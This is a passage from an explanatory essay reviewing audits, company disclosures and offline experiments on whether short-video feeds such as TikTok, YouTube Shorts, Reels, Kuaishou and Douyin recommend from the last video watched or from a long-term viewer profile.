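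The odd video may bring more repair videos, and the account then strengthens the effect by watching them or weakens it by skipping them. *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) reports that differences in watch time of 3 to 60 seconds led to large and persistent shifts in recommendations. A shift can persist because the system still uses the original signal, or because the first new recommendations led to further viewing that reinforced the shift. A researcher can avoid this feedback by making a fresh clone of the account for each measurement, requesting its upcoming videos and then discarding it.

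The effect may also fade with time rather than with the number of videos watched. Leaving one clone idle for a week while another keeps watching would help show which.

### Topics the viewer has never watched

A system could respond to a long history and still recommend only more of what that history contains. The fifth test is therefore whether a feed recommends topics a person has never watched, and whether the person then rates those videos highly. A last-video model that compares content could do this only by luck, whereas a viewer-preference model could learn that people with similar histories enjoy the new topic.

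A last-video model that relies on shared audiences could also recommend unfamiliar topics that viewers rate highly, as the concerts recommended after the Prodigy clip illustrate. High ratings would therefore show that a system can generalise, but not that it has a profile. To test for a profile, the researcher would need to combine this test with the first one and give people with different histories the same last video. If each person then got different unfamiliar topics and preferred their own to those recommended to others, their earlier viewing must have contributed.

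Some videos please almost everyone, so the ratings need a comparison too. Researchers could mix in unfamiliar videos from somebody else's feed without telling people which are which. In a related test using records from real users, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, inserted a video from one person's timeline into other people's timelines and checked how often it still appeared to match what came before. This tests whether a match is specific to one person, but not whether that person liked the video.

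Luo and colleagues' explanation of the bedtime campaign suggests that a topic's absence from a feed isn't good evidence that the viewer would dislike it.

### Copying a real viewer's history

An earlier experiment tried to separate viewers' influence on what they watch from the recommendation system's. It studied long-form YouTube, where viewers choose videos from a homepage or from a sidebar next to the current video. Critics had accused YouTube's recommendations of drawing people towards extreme political content. Viewing records could not settle this, because they show what people clicked on but not what they would have watched without the recommendations.

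Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, started from the records of real people in a US panel of desktop users. Four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from one person's history. One account then continued with the next 60 videos that the person had watched. The other three stopped copying and chose from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule:

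- **Up next:** always take the top video in the sidebar.
- **Random sidebar:** take any of the top 30 videos in the sidebar.
- **Random homepage:** take any of the top 15 videos on the homepage.

The researchers gave each video a political score based on its channel. They subtracted a rule-following account's score from the score of the account that kept copying the viewer. They treated the difference as the viewer's own preference, the part of the viewing that recommendations alone would not have produced.

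They did this for 125 histories, most of them from people who watched a lot of far-right content. On average, the rule-following accounts watched less partisan videos than the real person had, and the gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers. This is good evidence that YouTube's recommendations were not pushing those viewers further at the time. But earlier recommendations may have influenced the choices in the person's record, so the gap doesn't measure preference alone.

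The researchers also checked whether the system overreacted to a recent burst of far-right videos, as a last-video model might. The gap between the real viewer and the rule-following accounts generally widened after longer bursts. The researchers concluded that the bursts came from a change in what the viewer wanted, not a sudden push from the recommender. That seems reasonable, but the gap would also widen if the recommendations became more partisan and the viewer's own viewing shifted even faster.

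In a second experiment, accounts watched either 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history, then switched to the history of someone who mostly watched centrist channels. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, and the length of the earlier history made no real difference. The homepage changed more slowly, especially after the longer history. It still showed a small share of far-right videos 90 videos after the switch.

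Old viewing therefore affected two lists of recommendations on the same site for different lengths of time. This makes sense because the sidebar appears beside a particular video and the homepage does not. The accounts went through months' worth of viewing in two or three days, so the experiment cannot show whether YouTube discounts an old video by how many others have been watched since or by how much time has passed.

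The design would need changes for a short-video feed, because an account that only swipes cannot choose the next video in someone's history. Researchers would have to copy the history by cloning, then vary how long each account watches the videos the feed provides.

### What can distort the results

Accounts that behave identically do not get identical feeds. Boeker and Urman (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, ran 11 control scenarios in which paired accounts scrolled without interacting, and 66% to 70% of the posts still differed. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, found that hashtag similarity between accounts that behaved the same way averaged 11%, ranging from 2% to 28%. Even a system that only matched videos to the last one watched would therefore fail to produce matching feeds in the first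 test. A fair test would measure whether feeds differ more between accounts with different histories than between accounts with the same history.

Topic shares vary less than lists of videos, since two feeds can both be 40% comedy without having a clip in common, but the shares are still noisy. With 100 videos per account, the rise from 5% to 13% in the invented mixed feed is only about twice its standard error. Kaplan and colleagues often pooled 200 videos from each of two accounts, which would make the same rise about four times its standard error. That calculation treats every video as an independent draw, so it understates the standard error if videos on one topic arrive together. Repeating the test with new accounts is safer than collecting a longer feed from the old ones.

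The accounts should also run at the same time and from the same location. Boeker and Urman saw the differences between paired accounts drop suddenly around weekends, which they attributed to software updates. Popular content also changes, and Mosnar and colleagues warn that this alone can cause audits started only days apart to produce different findings.

Platforms show many of the same popular videos to everyone, especially on new accounts, which makes feeds look alike. This similarity could be mistaken for evidence of a last-video model in the first test and of a stable profile in the second. An account that shows no interest in anything provides a baseline, but researchers can't always run one. Baumann and colleagues created neutral accounts, but TikTok removed them, so the researchers estimated the baseline from accounts with other interests and from the early part of each feed.

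**Uneven supply.** In one baseline feed that Kaplan and colleagues recorded, 8.5% of videos were about cooking and only 1.5% each about fitness and sports betting. Reaching a 40% share would be nearly a fivefold increase for cooking and a 27-fold increase for fitness. A scarce topic may also run out of suitable videos sooner. In the table of which topic follows which, a plentiful topic could appear more often than a scarce one after every kind of video, even if the viewer liked both equally.

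A recommendation system can deliberately explore by showing unrelated videos, even when it has identified an interest correctly. Roughly a third of the videos in Baumann and colleagues' strongest cases were off-topic. If 30% of every feed ignored the viewer, a 35-point effect would shrink to 24.5 points. The effects of the last video and of the viewing history would shrink by the same fraction, so their ratio is more trustworthy than the size of either. TikTok also replaces videos that resemble their neighbours, which could hide the influence of the last video by making one repair video less likely to follow another.

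*Real-time Short Video Recommendation on Mobile Devices* (Gong, Qin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the Chinese app Kuaishou loads videos in batches, typically of fewer than ten, and that its server can't use a viewer's reactions until tens of seconds to several minutes later. *Dashlet* (2022) found that the TikTok app received ordered lists of ten videos and usually kept the openings of the next five ready to play. Boeker and Urman found that TikTok's website loaded videos in batches of about 30.

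The server sends videos in batches, so a test that looks only at the next few videos could miss even a strong last-video effect. In the two-interest test, most pairs of neighbouring videos come from the same batch, in an order the server chose before the viewer saw either. Pairs that span two batches are better evidence. Kuaishou's engineers partly solved the delay between batches by putting a small model on the phone, which reorders the waiting videos after each swipe. It can respond to the last video at once, but only by choosing among videos the server has already sent.

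Many researchers use hashtags to decide what a video is about, but many videos have none, and creators sometimes use coded tags to avoid moderation. The results also depend heavily on how researchers compare the tags. Mosnar and colleagues divided the number of hashtags two videos shared by the number of distinct hashtags on either. By this measure, most accounts in other countries scored about a tenth as high as the American accounts did with one another. When a single identical or overlapping tag counted as a match, the scores were around 65%, against 80–90% among the American accounts. The looser rule sensibly matches "cat" with "cutecat", but it would also match "cat" with "education", which contains the same letters.

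Chance matches can also look like personalisation. When Vombatkere and colleagues shuffled videos between users' timelines, their method still classified about 20% of the videos as matching the user's interests or earlier actions. Kaplan and colleagues used a language model to label videos from their descriptions, hashtags and other text. The model's cooking labels matched those of human raters about 94% of the time, but it missed about a fifth of the cooking videos. Text-based methods cannot recognise a topic that appears only in the picture or sound.

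### What the tests cannot show

These tests can show how much earlier viewing matters, but not which model the system uses. A lasting effect of history would fit either a stored profile or the equivalent sum of similarities. If history had no visible effect, the system might have no profile, or it might have a detailed one that the ranking step barely uses. A platform could also use a long-term profile to select ten videos and a last-video rule to order them. The topic shares would then suggest a long-term profile, while the sequence would suggest last-video matching.

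Another limitation is that automated accounts follow rules and have no tastes. If a program finishes every cooking video and its feed fills with cooking, the system has responded to the program's rule. A person who watches the same videos may like one cook's jokes and have no interest in food. Kaplan and colleagues' accounts watched or skipped videos and sometimes marked them "Not interested", but never liked, shared, commented or followed. Baumann and colleagues' accounts liked and rewatched every matching video and followed its creator. Few people are that consistent, so how fast a feed adapts to such accounts is a poor estimate of how fast it would adapt to a person.

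Researchers have tried to make the simulated behaviour more lifelike. *PersonaAct* (2026) describes agents with distinct personas that use Bilibili, Kuaishou and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. After 400 steps, the agents switch to a reversed persona, and the researchers measure how far the feed changes. This can test how a feed responds when behaviour changes, but testing whether it finds new topics that viewers like requires ratings from people, because simulated viewers have no enjoyment to report.

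## What the companies say their systems do

The companies have published some information about the models that run their feeds. Their engineering papers are detailed, but the best-known ones on YouTube are at least ten years old. Their current help pages give little idea of how a system weighs one signal against another.

### YouTube's systems of 2010 and 2016

*The YouTube video recommendation system* (Davidson, Liebald and colleagues, RecSys 2010) describes YouTube's recommender at the time, an item-similarity model. It found related videos by counting shared viewers. To make recommendations for someone, it started from a set of seed videos, which can cover much more of a person's history than the last video watched.

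Greg Linden, one of the developers of Amazon's method, quoted YouTube's results in a blog post, *YouTube uses Amazon's recommendation* (2011), and recognised the system as a variant of Amazon's. Recommendations accounted for about 60% of video clicks from the home page, and recommendations based on shared viewing did about twice as well as a list of the most-viewed videos. These results are good evidence that personalising the page helps, but they do not show that item similarity works better than a viewer profile, because a most-viewed list uses neither.

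By 2016 YouTube was using one neural network to select candidate videos and another to rank them. The first averaged the embeddings of the videos a person had watched. According to the summary of *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations*, the engineers took this idea from "bag of words" language models, which ignore word order. An average gives the latest video no extra weight, so this step was close to the opposite of matching videos to the last one watched, although the ranking network could still have favoured recent viewing.

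The 2016 system was more like the 2010 one than it looks. Scoring a candidate against an average of embeddings is equivalent to adding up its similarities to each of them, so the real difference was the 2016 network's further layers.

Both systems are years old, and YouTube may have since replaced them. They show that its personal recommendations were based on more than the last video watched long before it had a short-video feed.

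### What YouTube says now

YouTube's current help page lists five places where recommendations appear: the homepage, the "Up Next" suggestions beside a playing video, the Shorts player, pages devoted to topics such as music, and channel pages. It gives a main signal for only two of them. YouTube says "Up Next" suggestions depend mainly on the video the person is currently watching, and homepage recommendations depend mainly on watch history. Someone who has turned watch history off and has no significant past history sees no recommended videos on the homepage.

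YouTube therefore uses something like both approaches, each on a different part of its site. This fits the experiment by Hosseinmardi and colleagues, in which the influence of an account's old viewing faded much faster in the sidebar than on the homepage. The leather boot videos also appeared on the homepage, where YouTube says history matters most.

Even the Up Next suggestions depend partly on the viewer's watch history. In a longer blog post, YouTube describes someone watching a video about the COVID-19 vaccine. Alongside other vaccine videos, the panel offers a *Saturday Night Live* sketch and a talk about the "Super Mario Effect", which the system chose based on the person's watch history. Similarity to the current video can also be judged in more than one way. *Up Next*, a Google paper on related videos, started with a method that suggested videos people were likely to watch along with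 the current one, then added information about topics. The suggestions improved in a large test on live YouTube traffic.

YouTube does not say whether Shorts, its product closest to TikTok, learns a viewer's tastes or only matches videos to the last one watched. It says only that the feed is "personalized to reflect what we think you want to see next," and names no main signal. The help page describes only Up Next as suggesting videos based on the current one, so its statement about "a video to play next" does not clearly apply to Shorts, even though one Short always follows another. YouTube also does not say that Shorts follows the homepage's rule. The help page lists signals for the system as a whole, including watch history, searches, subscriptions, likes, dislikes and surveys, but not how much each counts in Shorts.

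In the blog post, YouTube explains what it means by learning from viewers. If people who like the same tennis videos as you also enjoy jazz, the system may recommend jazz even if you have never watched any. A system could produce the same result by counting the viewers that videos share, without a profile of your tastes, as with the concerts recommended after the Prodigy clip.

YouTube has also changed what it tries to predict. In 2012 it added watch time to its signals, after finding that people often clicked on videos and didn't watch them, and views immediately fell by 20%. It later began asking people to rate videos from one to five stars, and trained a model to predict the ratings of everyone who doesn't answer. If someone shares everything they watch, including videos they rate badly, YouTube says the system learns to give that person's shares little weight. This requires some record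 of how the person behaves, but not necessarily of what subjects they like.

### TikTok's public account

TikTok first explained its recommendations in a June 2020 post, according to Tech Brew's *TikTok Provides Details on Recommendation System* (2020). In a version dated November 2023, TikTok says the feed reflects "preferences unique to each user" and roughly ranks its signals by importance. Finishing a longer video is a strong sign of interest, while being in the same country as the video's creator is a weak one. Device and language settings also get less weight because users do not choose them to express a preference. A creator's follower count is not a direct factor.

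TikTok's later overview is more specific about method. It says that if another user has engaged with two of the same videos as you, the system may predict that you will also engage with a third video that user has interacted with. This is collaborative filtering in its simplest form, though TikTok describes it in terms of preferences.

TikTok lists "videos you've recently interacted with" among its inputs, including those the viewer finished, liked or skipped. If the plural is literal, the system uses more than the last video watched. But TikTok does not define "recently", which could mean the past hour or the past several months. The company also says it generally won't show two videos in a row by the same creator, which would be one crude way to match the last video.

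TikTok lets users refresh their feed, but an expert quoted by the Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for a healthier internet, says that this doesn't delete any data from TikTok's servers. The expert says the feed shows new topics for a while and then brings back the old ones. If so, TikTok keeps a usable record of past interests even while the feed shows little sign of them. However, this is an outsider's description, and a stored viewing history alone would be enough to bring the topics back.

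### Fast updates and the look of a last-video feed

The most detailed public account of fast learning comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. In *Monolith*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) describe a system for tasks such as ranking short videos and choosing advertisements. They say it runs in BytePlus Recommend, a ByteDance product for other businesses, but do not mention TikTok. The paper is therefore good evidence of what ByteDance could build in 2022, but weaker evidence of what TikTok runs.

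Many recommenders train on stored data, go into service, and stay the same until the next round of training. Monolith keeps training while in service. It pairs each user action with the information the model had when it made the recommendation, and trains the model on that pair. It then copies the changes to the machines that serve recommendations.

A full copy would take too long, because the models usually occupy several terabytes. Monolith therefore copies only the embeddings that have changed since the last update, about once a minute. If 100,000 embeddings of 1,024 numbers each change in a minute, the copy is about 400 megabytes. The network's other weights, which all users share, change more slowly, so Monolith copies them once a day.

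Liu and colleagues justify frequent updates by saying that a user interested in one topic "could shift their zeal every next minute." Their experiments don't test this directly. On a public set of advertising data, shortening the update interval from five hours to 30 minutes raised AUC from 79.66 to 79.80 on a scale of 100. In a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, continuous training improved AUC by 14% to 18% over training in batches. The benefit evidently depends heavily on the setting. Training on recent data also teaches a model about new advertisements, so even the large gain may have little to do with changes in what individual users wanted.

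A system that updates quickly can still have a long memory. Monolith deletes a user's or video's embedding after a set period without activity, but if someone keeps watching, it keeps their embedding and adjusts it with each update.

A profile of this kind can easily be mistaken for a last-video model. Suppose a viewer's profile is 0.9 for comedy and 0.1 for home repair, and that finishing a repair video moves the repair number halfway to 1, while skipping one moves it halfway to 0. These numbers are invented. The viewer now finishes four repair videos in a row:

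| Event | Comedy | Repair | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.10 | Comedy |
| First repair video finished | 0.90 | 0.55 | Comedy |
| Second finished | 0.90 | 0.78 | Comedy |
| Third finished | 0.90 | 0.89 | Comedy |
| Fourth finished | 0.90 | 0.94 | Repair |
| Next repair video skipped | 0.90 | 0.47 | Comedy |

With updates every minute, the feed could switch to repair videos within a few minutes. The viewer would probably conclude that it was matching whatever they had just watched, although the comedy number never changed. The skip reveals the profile because comedy returns to first place without the viewer watching another comedy clip, whereas a last-video model would still be matching the fourth repair video.

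A feed can react quickly even without retraining. If a system calculates a viewer's profile from the viewing history each time it needs recommendations, a new video in the history changes the profile at once. A quick response is therefore weak evidence of how much of the history the system uses, and the kinds of videos the feed returns to afterwards are better evidence.

### Meta's system cards

Meta publishes "system cards", short descriptions of the software behind each part of its apps. It released the first 22 in 2023 with a post, *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram*, by Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs. Clegg said Meta had to withhold some signals it uses to detect harmful content, in case people used them to get around its defences.

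The card for Facebook Reels, which Meta updated in June 2026, lists ten predictions the system makes about each reel, such as whether the viewer will like it, finish it or hide it. Each prediction has its own list of signals. All ten lists include the reels that the person has recently liked, watched, shared or commented on. Four also include how well the reel's topic matches the topics the person tends to watch or click. Those four are for predicting whether the person will ask for less of this content, hide the reel, start a viewing session after clicking it, or move on to the next reel.

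Facebook Reels thus uses both recent activity and longer-running habits. Topic habits are missing from the lists for watch time, likes and finishing a reel, but Meta says it lists only some of the significant predictions and signals, so the model may still use them there. The word "recently" has the same problem here as in TikTok's account.

Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system*, updated in November 2025, covers the full-screen Reels feed. Among other things, the system predicts whether the viewer will watch less than three seconds of a reel, which is close to predicting a skip. Meta lists five signals for this prediction, all concerning how other people responded to the reel, such as how often they watched at least three seconds or dismissed it. If the list is representative, the feed seems well matched partly because it avoids videos most people skip, which a system can do without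 knowing anything about the viewer.

A few signals have definite time limits. The most useful examples are in the Instagram card and Meta's *Facebook Video AI system* (updated in March 2025), which covers a tab with reels and longer videos.

| Period | Signal | Feed |
|---|---|---|
| Past hour | Whose reels the person commented on | Instagram Reels |
| Past week | How many times the person hid something | Facebook Video |
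| Past 14 days | How many videos of similar length the person watched for over 30 seconds | Facebook Video |
| Past month | How many videos the person liked | Facebook Video |
| No stated limit | Whose reels the person commented on; how many videos of similar length the person watched for over 30 seconds | Instagram Reels; Facebook Video |

A system that only matched videos to the last one watched would not need a 14-day count. Recording the same habit over both a short and a long period also lets the system detect when someone's behaviour has changed. So if the cards are accurate, neither of these feeds relies only on the latest video. But several of the habits have little to do with which subjects a viewer likes. Someone who often watches two-minute videos to the end might do so whether they are about cookery, football or anything else.

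Meta has said more about its newest models for advertising than about those for Reels. In March 2026, Meta (2026) described the Adaptive Ranking Model, which it compares with a large language model in size and complexity. The model had been choosing ads on Instagram since late 2025, and ad clicks had risen by 5% among the targeted users. Digiday's *‘Not a big part of the work’* reports that Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said the same month that using large language models for ranking was still a bet on the future. The two statements are compatible because a ranking model can be as large as a language model but still be a different kind of model.

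In July Meta (2026) described another advertising system, designed to use a person's few recorded actions to infer "latent" interests that those actions do not directly reveal. This makes it more plausible that Meta does something similar for Reels, but a system built to find likely buyers for advertisers need not resemble one that picks the next video.

### Lists of inferred interests

Instagram users can now see a list of topics that the company's software has inferred they like. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced the feature, called "Your Algorithm", for Reels in December 2025. Instagram extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and to the main feed in June. Users can delete topics, add new ones, or ask for more or less of something. *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations* (Sunil,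 2026) reported that the feature reached Facebook's Feed and Reels in October. Facebook users can change their listed interests by writing to a chatbot, according to *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026).

The words in a list such as "comedy, home repair, running" come from language models, according to a June 2026 post by Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, that Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* reproduces. People cannot read the embeddings that ranking systems use, but language models can now describe a cluster of similar videos in ordinary language. Such a list may therefore be less direct evidence of a viewer-preference model than it looks.

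The words therefore describe the material afterwards, and the ranking model may never have used them. The list does show that Instagram keeps enough of a person's activity to pick out several interests. Tessa Lyons, a vice president at Instagram quoted in Net Influencer's *Instagram Launches ‘Your Algorithm’ Tool For Reels Content Customization*, says that AI summarises interests "based on your activity". But a program could write such a summary from the last 200 videos even if the feed matched only the latest one, or if it came from an item-similarity model with no stored profile. An interest missing from the list may still affect the feed through an embedding that nobody has put into words.

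Better evidence has been available since June 2026. Instagram says that when it recommends a post because of one of the listed interests, it labels the post, for example "From Running". For those posts, the list is an input to the recommendations and not just a description of them. A stored list of interests used this way is a viewer profile, even if the user has corrected parts of it. The labels don't show how the system chose the unlabelled posts, or whether it relied on such a list before the feature existed.

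The controls also allow a simple experiment. A researcher could delete "home repair" from the list on one of two cloned accounts and have both keep watching repair videos. If the topic's share of the feed fell on the edited account and stayed down, the list would clearly influence the feed. If the share soon recovered, recent viewing would probably outweigh the list. Adding a topic that an account has never watched would test whether the feed responds to instructions, but it would not measure how well the system infers tastes.

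### Checking TikTok's explanations

In December 2022 TikTok (2022) announced a tool called "Why this video", which users open from the share menu to see why TikTok recommended a particular video. The company said it had tried to make the technical details easier to understand by breaking them down into reasons such as the user's interactions.

*Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2024) used automated accounts to test the reasons TikTok gives for recommending videos. The researchers controlled everything the accounts did, so they could compare TikTok's explanations with a complete record of each account's behaviour and with information about the videos. TikTok always included some generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country". Many of the personal reasons were wrong. For example, TikTok gave the reason "You commented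 on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended to an account that had never commented on anything.

A reason given for every video cannot explain why a particular viewer got a particular one, even when it is true. The explanations that cite comments are a worse problem, because those comments did not exist. Most real users could not have caught the mistake. Someone who had commented on a few videos would probably have believed the explanation and taken it as a sign that TikTok knew them well.

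The audit is a strong reason not to use explanations like TikTok's as evidence of what the system has learned. It doesn't show that TikTok's ranking is impersonal or that the company's general account of the For You feed is false. The explanations probably come from separate software that is only loosely connected to the ranking models, and TikTok may have improved the tool since the study. Meta describes its equivalent for Reels, "Why Am I Seeing This?", more cautiously. Clegg says it shows how a person's earlier activity "may have informed" the models.

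## Tests on viewing logs of whether a longer history helps

Platform engineers can test their models on viewing records that outsiders never see. If a model that uses thousands of past videos predicts viewing no better than one that uses only the last one watched, learning the viewer's long-term tastes would add little to the feed.

Researchers use two kinds of test. In an offline test, they train a model on stored logs and check how well it predicts later views that they left out of the training data. In a live A/B test, they divide viewers into groups at random, let a different model choose each group's videos, and compare how much people watch. Offline tests are easy enough to repeat with many history lengths, but only an A/B test measures how people respond to videos that the old system would not have chosen.

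### Longer histories on Kuaishou and Douyin

*TWIN* (2023) describes an offline test at Kuaishou using logs from about 346 million people, who watched an average of 134 videos a day. On each of five consecutive days, the models trained on 23 hours of data and predicted clicks in the following hour. The Deep Interest Network used each person's latest 100 videos, which is less than an average day's viewing. Kuaishou's own model searched the latest 10,000, roughly four months' viewing for the average user, and picked the 100 most relevant to the candidate video.

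AUC was 0.7873 with the short history and 0.7962 with the long one. Given 1,000 pairs of a clicked and an unclicked video, the model would rank the clicked video higher in about nine more pairs with the long history than with the short one.

The longer history explains only part of the improvement. Another model had the same 10,000 videos but picked those in the candidate's category, out of 37 broad categories. It scored 0.7901, achieving about a third of the improvement. The rest came from judging relevance more finely, although a finer search would be of little use without a long history.

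*ECHO* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) also reports a test at Kuaishou that changed only the length of the viewing history. The test calculated AUC separately for each person and averaged the results, so a model could not score higher by predicting which people click more than others. Extending one model's history from 5,000 videos to 50,000 raised the score slightly, from 0.6598 to 0.6645.

A more revealing test compared a model that could keep 10,000 videos from anywhere in a person's history with one limited to the latest 10,000. The first model's advantage was 0.045% for people with fewer than 10,000 videos in total and 1.279% for those with more than 50,000. This is good evidence that old viewing contains useful information, because the advantage grew with the amount of old viewing excluded from the second model.

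Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, has tested even longer histories. *Make It Long, Keep It Fast* (Guan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the history from 2,000 videos to 10,000, and AUC for predicting whether a viewer would finish a video rose by 0.30%. *SequenceO1* (Guan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended it from 512 videos to as many as 100,000, which a Douyin user can accumulate in a year, and AUC rose by 1.29%.

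Comparing every candidate with 100,000 past videos takes too much computing for daily use. The 2026 model therefore compresses the history into a "sketch" of about 1,000 embeddings. It makes the sketch before receiving the candidates and can reuse it for up to an hour, but it processes the latest 10,000 videos again for each request. In the offline test, the sketch kept 83% of the gain from the full history. Other summaries of the same history, also about 1,000 embeddings long, did much worse. Grouping the videos into clusters gained 0.30%, and averaging each run of neighbouring videos gained 0.46%.

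The sketch is effectively a viewer profile, and Guan and colleagues say that the system runs on all of Douyin's traffic. This is much stronger evidence of a lasting viewer profile than anything in TikTok's help pages, though it doesn't establish that TikTok uses the same model.

### Why half a percent matters

These gains are small, but according to *TWIN*, an AUC improvement of 0.05% is enough to bring business gains at Kuaishou, and a 0.1% rise in watch time is significant.

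With billions of recorded views, random error is very small. Kuaishou's AUC scores typically varied by only about 0.0001 from day to day, so a difference of 0.0089 is far too large to be chance. The gain from a longer history is also in addition to what the models can predict from other information. They already use the viewer's age and location and the video's topic and popularity, and every model in the 2023 comparison had a separate component for the latest 50 videos.

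A small increase in viewing time is commercially valuable because so many people watch. If 400 million people each spend two hours a day on an app, a new model that raises viewing time by 0.24% would add about 17 seconds a day per person, which nobody would notice, but about 1.9 million hours a day in total.

In a week-long A/B test, Li and colleagues' model raised time spent on Kuaishou by 0.24%. On Kuaishou Lite, a separate version of the app, it raised time spent by 0.37%. In month-long tests on Douyin, the 2025 model raised time spent in the app by 0.93%, and the 2026 model raised viewing time by 1.50%.

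None of these A/B tests shows how much a long history helps, because the control groups' recommendations also used long histories. On Douyin, the 2025 model replaced a component that already searched 10,000 videos, and the 2026 model replaced one that grouped a person's lifetime viewing into clusters. The same problem affects the 2023 Kuaishou test, in which watch time rose by 1.4% to 2.8% over the better of two earlier methods. The results show that these companies keep finding better ways to use old viewing, but not how much less people would watch if recommendations were based only on the last video, or even the last hundred.

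In the 2026 Douyin test, viewing time rose by 2.15% among the least active users and by 1.27% among the most active. If the longer history were the main cause, we might expect the reverse, because heavy users have the longest histories. Some of the gain may have come from other improvements to the model. After seeing a similar pattern in 2025, Guan and colleagues suggested that the new model helps most when recent behaviour is sparse. That is also plausible, since old viewing may be most of the data the system has on someone who has hardly opened the app this month.

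### How much the latest videos matter

The shortest histories in these company tests contain 100 to several thousand videos, so the tests don't directly examine a last-video model. Pandey, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test in *Explainability-Guided History Distillation for Efficient Sequential Recommendation*. They took trained models and cut each person's history to various lengths, down to a single item, keeping either the latest items, random items, or the items that had most influenced the model's prediction.

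The test used film ratings from MovieLens and short-video data from Kuaishou. The table gives results for SASRec, a widely used model that processes a history in order. Each figure is the average accuracy across all the shortened history lengths, as a percentage of the accuracy with the full history.

| Items kept | Film ratings | Short videos |
|---|---|---|
| Latest | 97% | 94% |
| Random | 68% | 90% |
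| Most influential | 96% | 118% |

For films, the latest ratings were far more useful than a random selection, but for short videos, the latest ones watched were hardly more useful than random ones. With another model, BERT4Rec, random videos did slightly better than the latest ones. If a viewer's next video depended mainly on the one before, we would expect the latest videos to be much more useful than random ones.

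The 118% means that discarding much of the history improved the predictions. A long history evidently contains many videos that make the predictions worse, so extra length helps only if the model can pick out the relevant parts. But the comparison with films is suggestive at most, because the short-video results varied a lot between runs and accuracy was very low in absolute terms. SASRec's best score for picking the next video out of about 1.1 million was about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1.

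Li and colleagues found something similar when they trained a model on full histories and noted which 100 past videos it scored as most relevant to each candidate. A person's latest 10,000 videos included 58% of them, while a random 10,000 included 49%. This result relies on the model's relevance scores, which work much like attention weights, which set how much each part of a model's input counts. Pandey and colleagues found that one method of choosing items by attention weights did worse on average than keeping the latest items, so such weights can be a poor guide to which items matter.

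Recency mattered in a test of the 2025 Douyin model, which was trained on shortened histories to save computing. Keeping the most recent videos improved AUC by 0.21%, while keeping a random selection brought no improvement. However, the test compared ways of training the model, and did not show which videos it needs when making a recommendation.

*LONGER* (2025) reports a stronger result for recency, also from Douyin but in advertising. The models used page views, clicks and earlier conversions to predict whether an advertisement would lead to a conversion, such as a purchase. The Deep Interest Network improved AUC over a base model by 0.87% with only the latest 50 events and by 1.21% with a longer history, so the latest 50 events supplied about seven-tenths of the gain. People about to buy something have probably looked at similar products recently, but recent activity may not predict entertainment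 choices as well, so this result should not count as evidence about the video feed.

### Simple models on shopping and music data

Researchers outside the companies mostly work with smaller public datasets, where simple models have done surprisingly well. Many of these datasets record sessions, meaning single visits to a shop or music service. *Evaluation of Session-based Recommendation Algorithms* (2018) describes nearest-neighbour methods, which find past sessions similar to the current one and recommend other items from them. Some versions give more weight to the latest items in the current session.

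*Empirical Analysis of Session-Based Recommendation Algorithms* (2019) compared twelve methods, six of them recent neural networks, and found that the nearest-neighbour methods did better in most cases. *Session-aware Recommendation* (2020) also tested neural networks that use a person's earlier sessions as well as the current one. On data from the music service Last.fm, nearest-neighbour methods scored highest on most measures of accuracy. In one comparison, nearly every method that used only the current session beat every neural network that also used earlier ones.

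Models with longer memories did fail in these tests, but the results don't support last-video matching, because a nearest-neighbour method compares the whole current session with other people's. The tests also predate the large models that Kuaishou and Douyin now use.

More recent work tests how well models can recommend using only the last item. *An Embarrassingly Simple Graph Heuristic Reveals Shortcut-Solvable Benchmarks for Sequential Recommendation* (2026) finds that a model needs little beyond the latest item on many datasets of Amazon reviews, partly because people often review similar products one after another. *Do Sequential Recommendation Benchmarks Really Require Higher-Order Sequence Modelling?* (2026) reports that a model using only the last item did surprisingly well on five standard datasets, although adding several other recent items helped.

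The Amazon result is weak evidence about video feeds, because the Amazon datasets contain almost no long histories. The average person in the beauty products dataset has about nine items, while the average Kuaishou user watched 14,500 videos in six months.

### Shuffling the history

Another test is to shuffle a person's history. This should make a last-video model's predictions much worse, because the last item is now a random one, but it would not change a profile that weights every item equally. Klenitskiy, Volodkevich and colleagues (2024) did this with 15 datasets in *Does It Look Sequential?*. They trained SASRec on histories in the correct order, then shuffled the histories they used for testing. The table shows the change in how often the next item appeared among the model's top ten recommendations.

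| Dataset | Type | Change after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 30Music | Music | −90% |
| Zvuk | Music | −68% |
| MovieLens-20M | Films | −59% |
| MegaMarket | Shopping | −47% |
| Amazon Beauty | Shopping | −39% |
| RetailRocket | Shopping | −4% |
| Yelp | Reviews of local businesses | −2% |

The order of items in a user's history matters a great deal for music, probably because people play albums and playlists in sequence. How much it matters varies widely across the shopping datasets, and it hardly matters for Yelp. None of the 15 datasets contains short videos.

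Shuffling a history also moves its last item, so a large fall doesn't show that the model needs the whole sequence. *Markovian Pre-Trained Transformer for Next-Item Recommendation* (2026) keeps the last item in place and shuffles the rest. It concludes that the entire sequence is essentially equivalent to the latest item plus an unordered collection of the others, which indicates what kind of person the user is. If short-video feeds work this way too, both sides are partly right, because the last video has a special role and the rest of the history acts as a profile.

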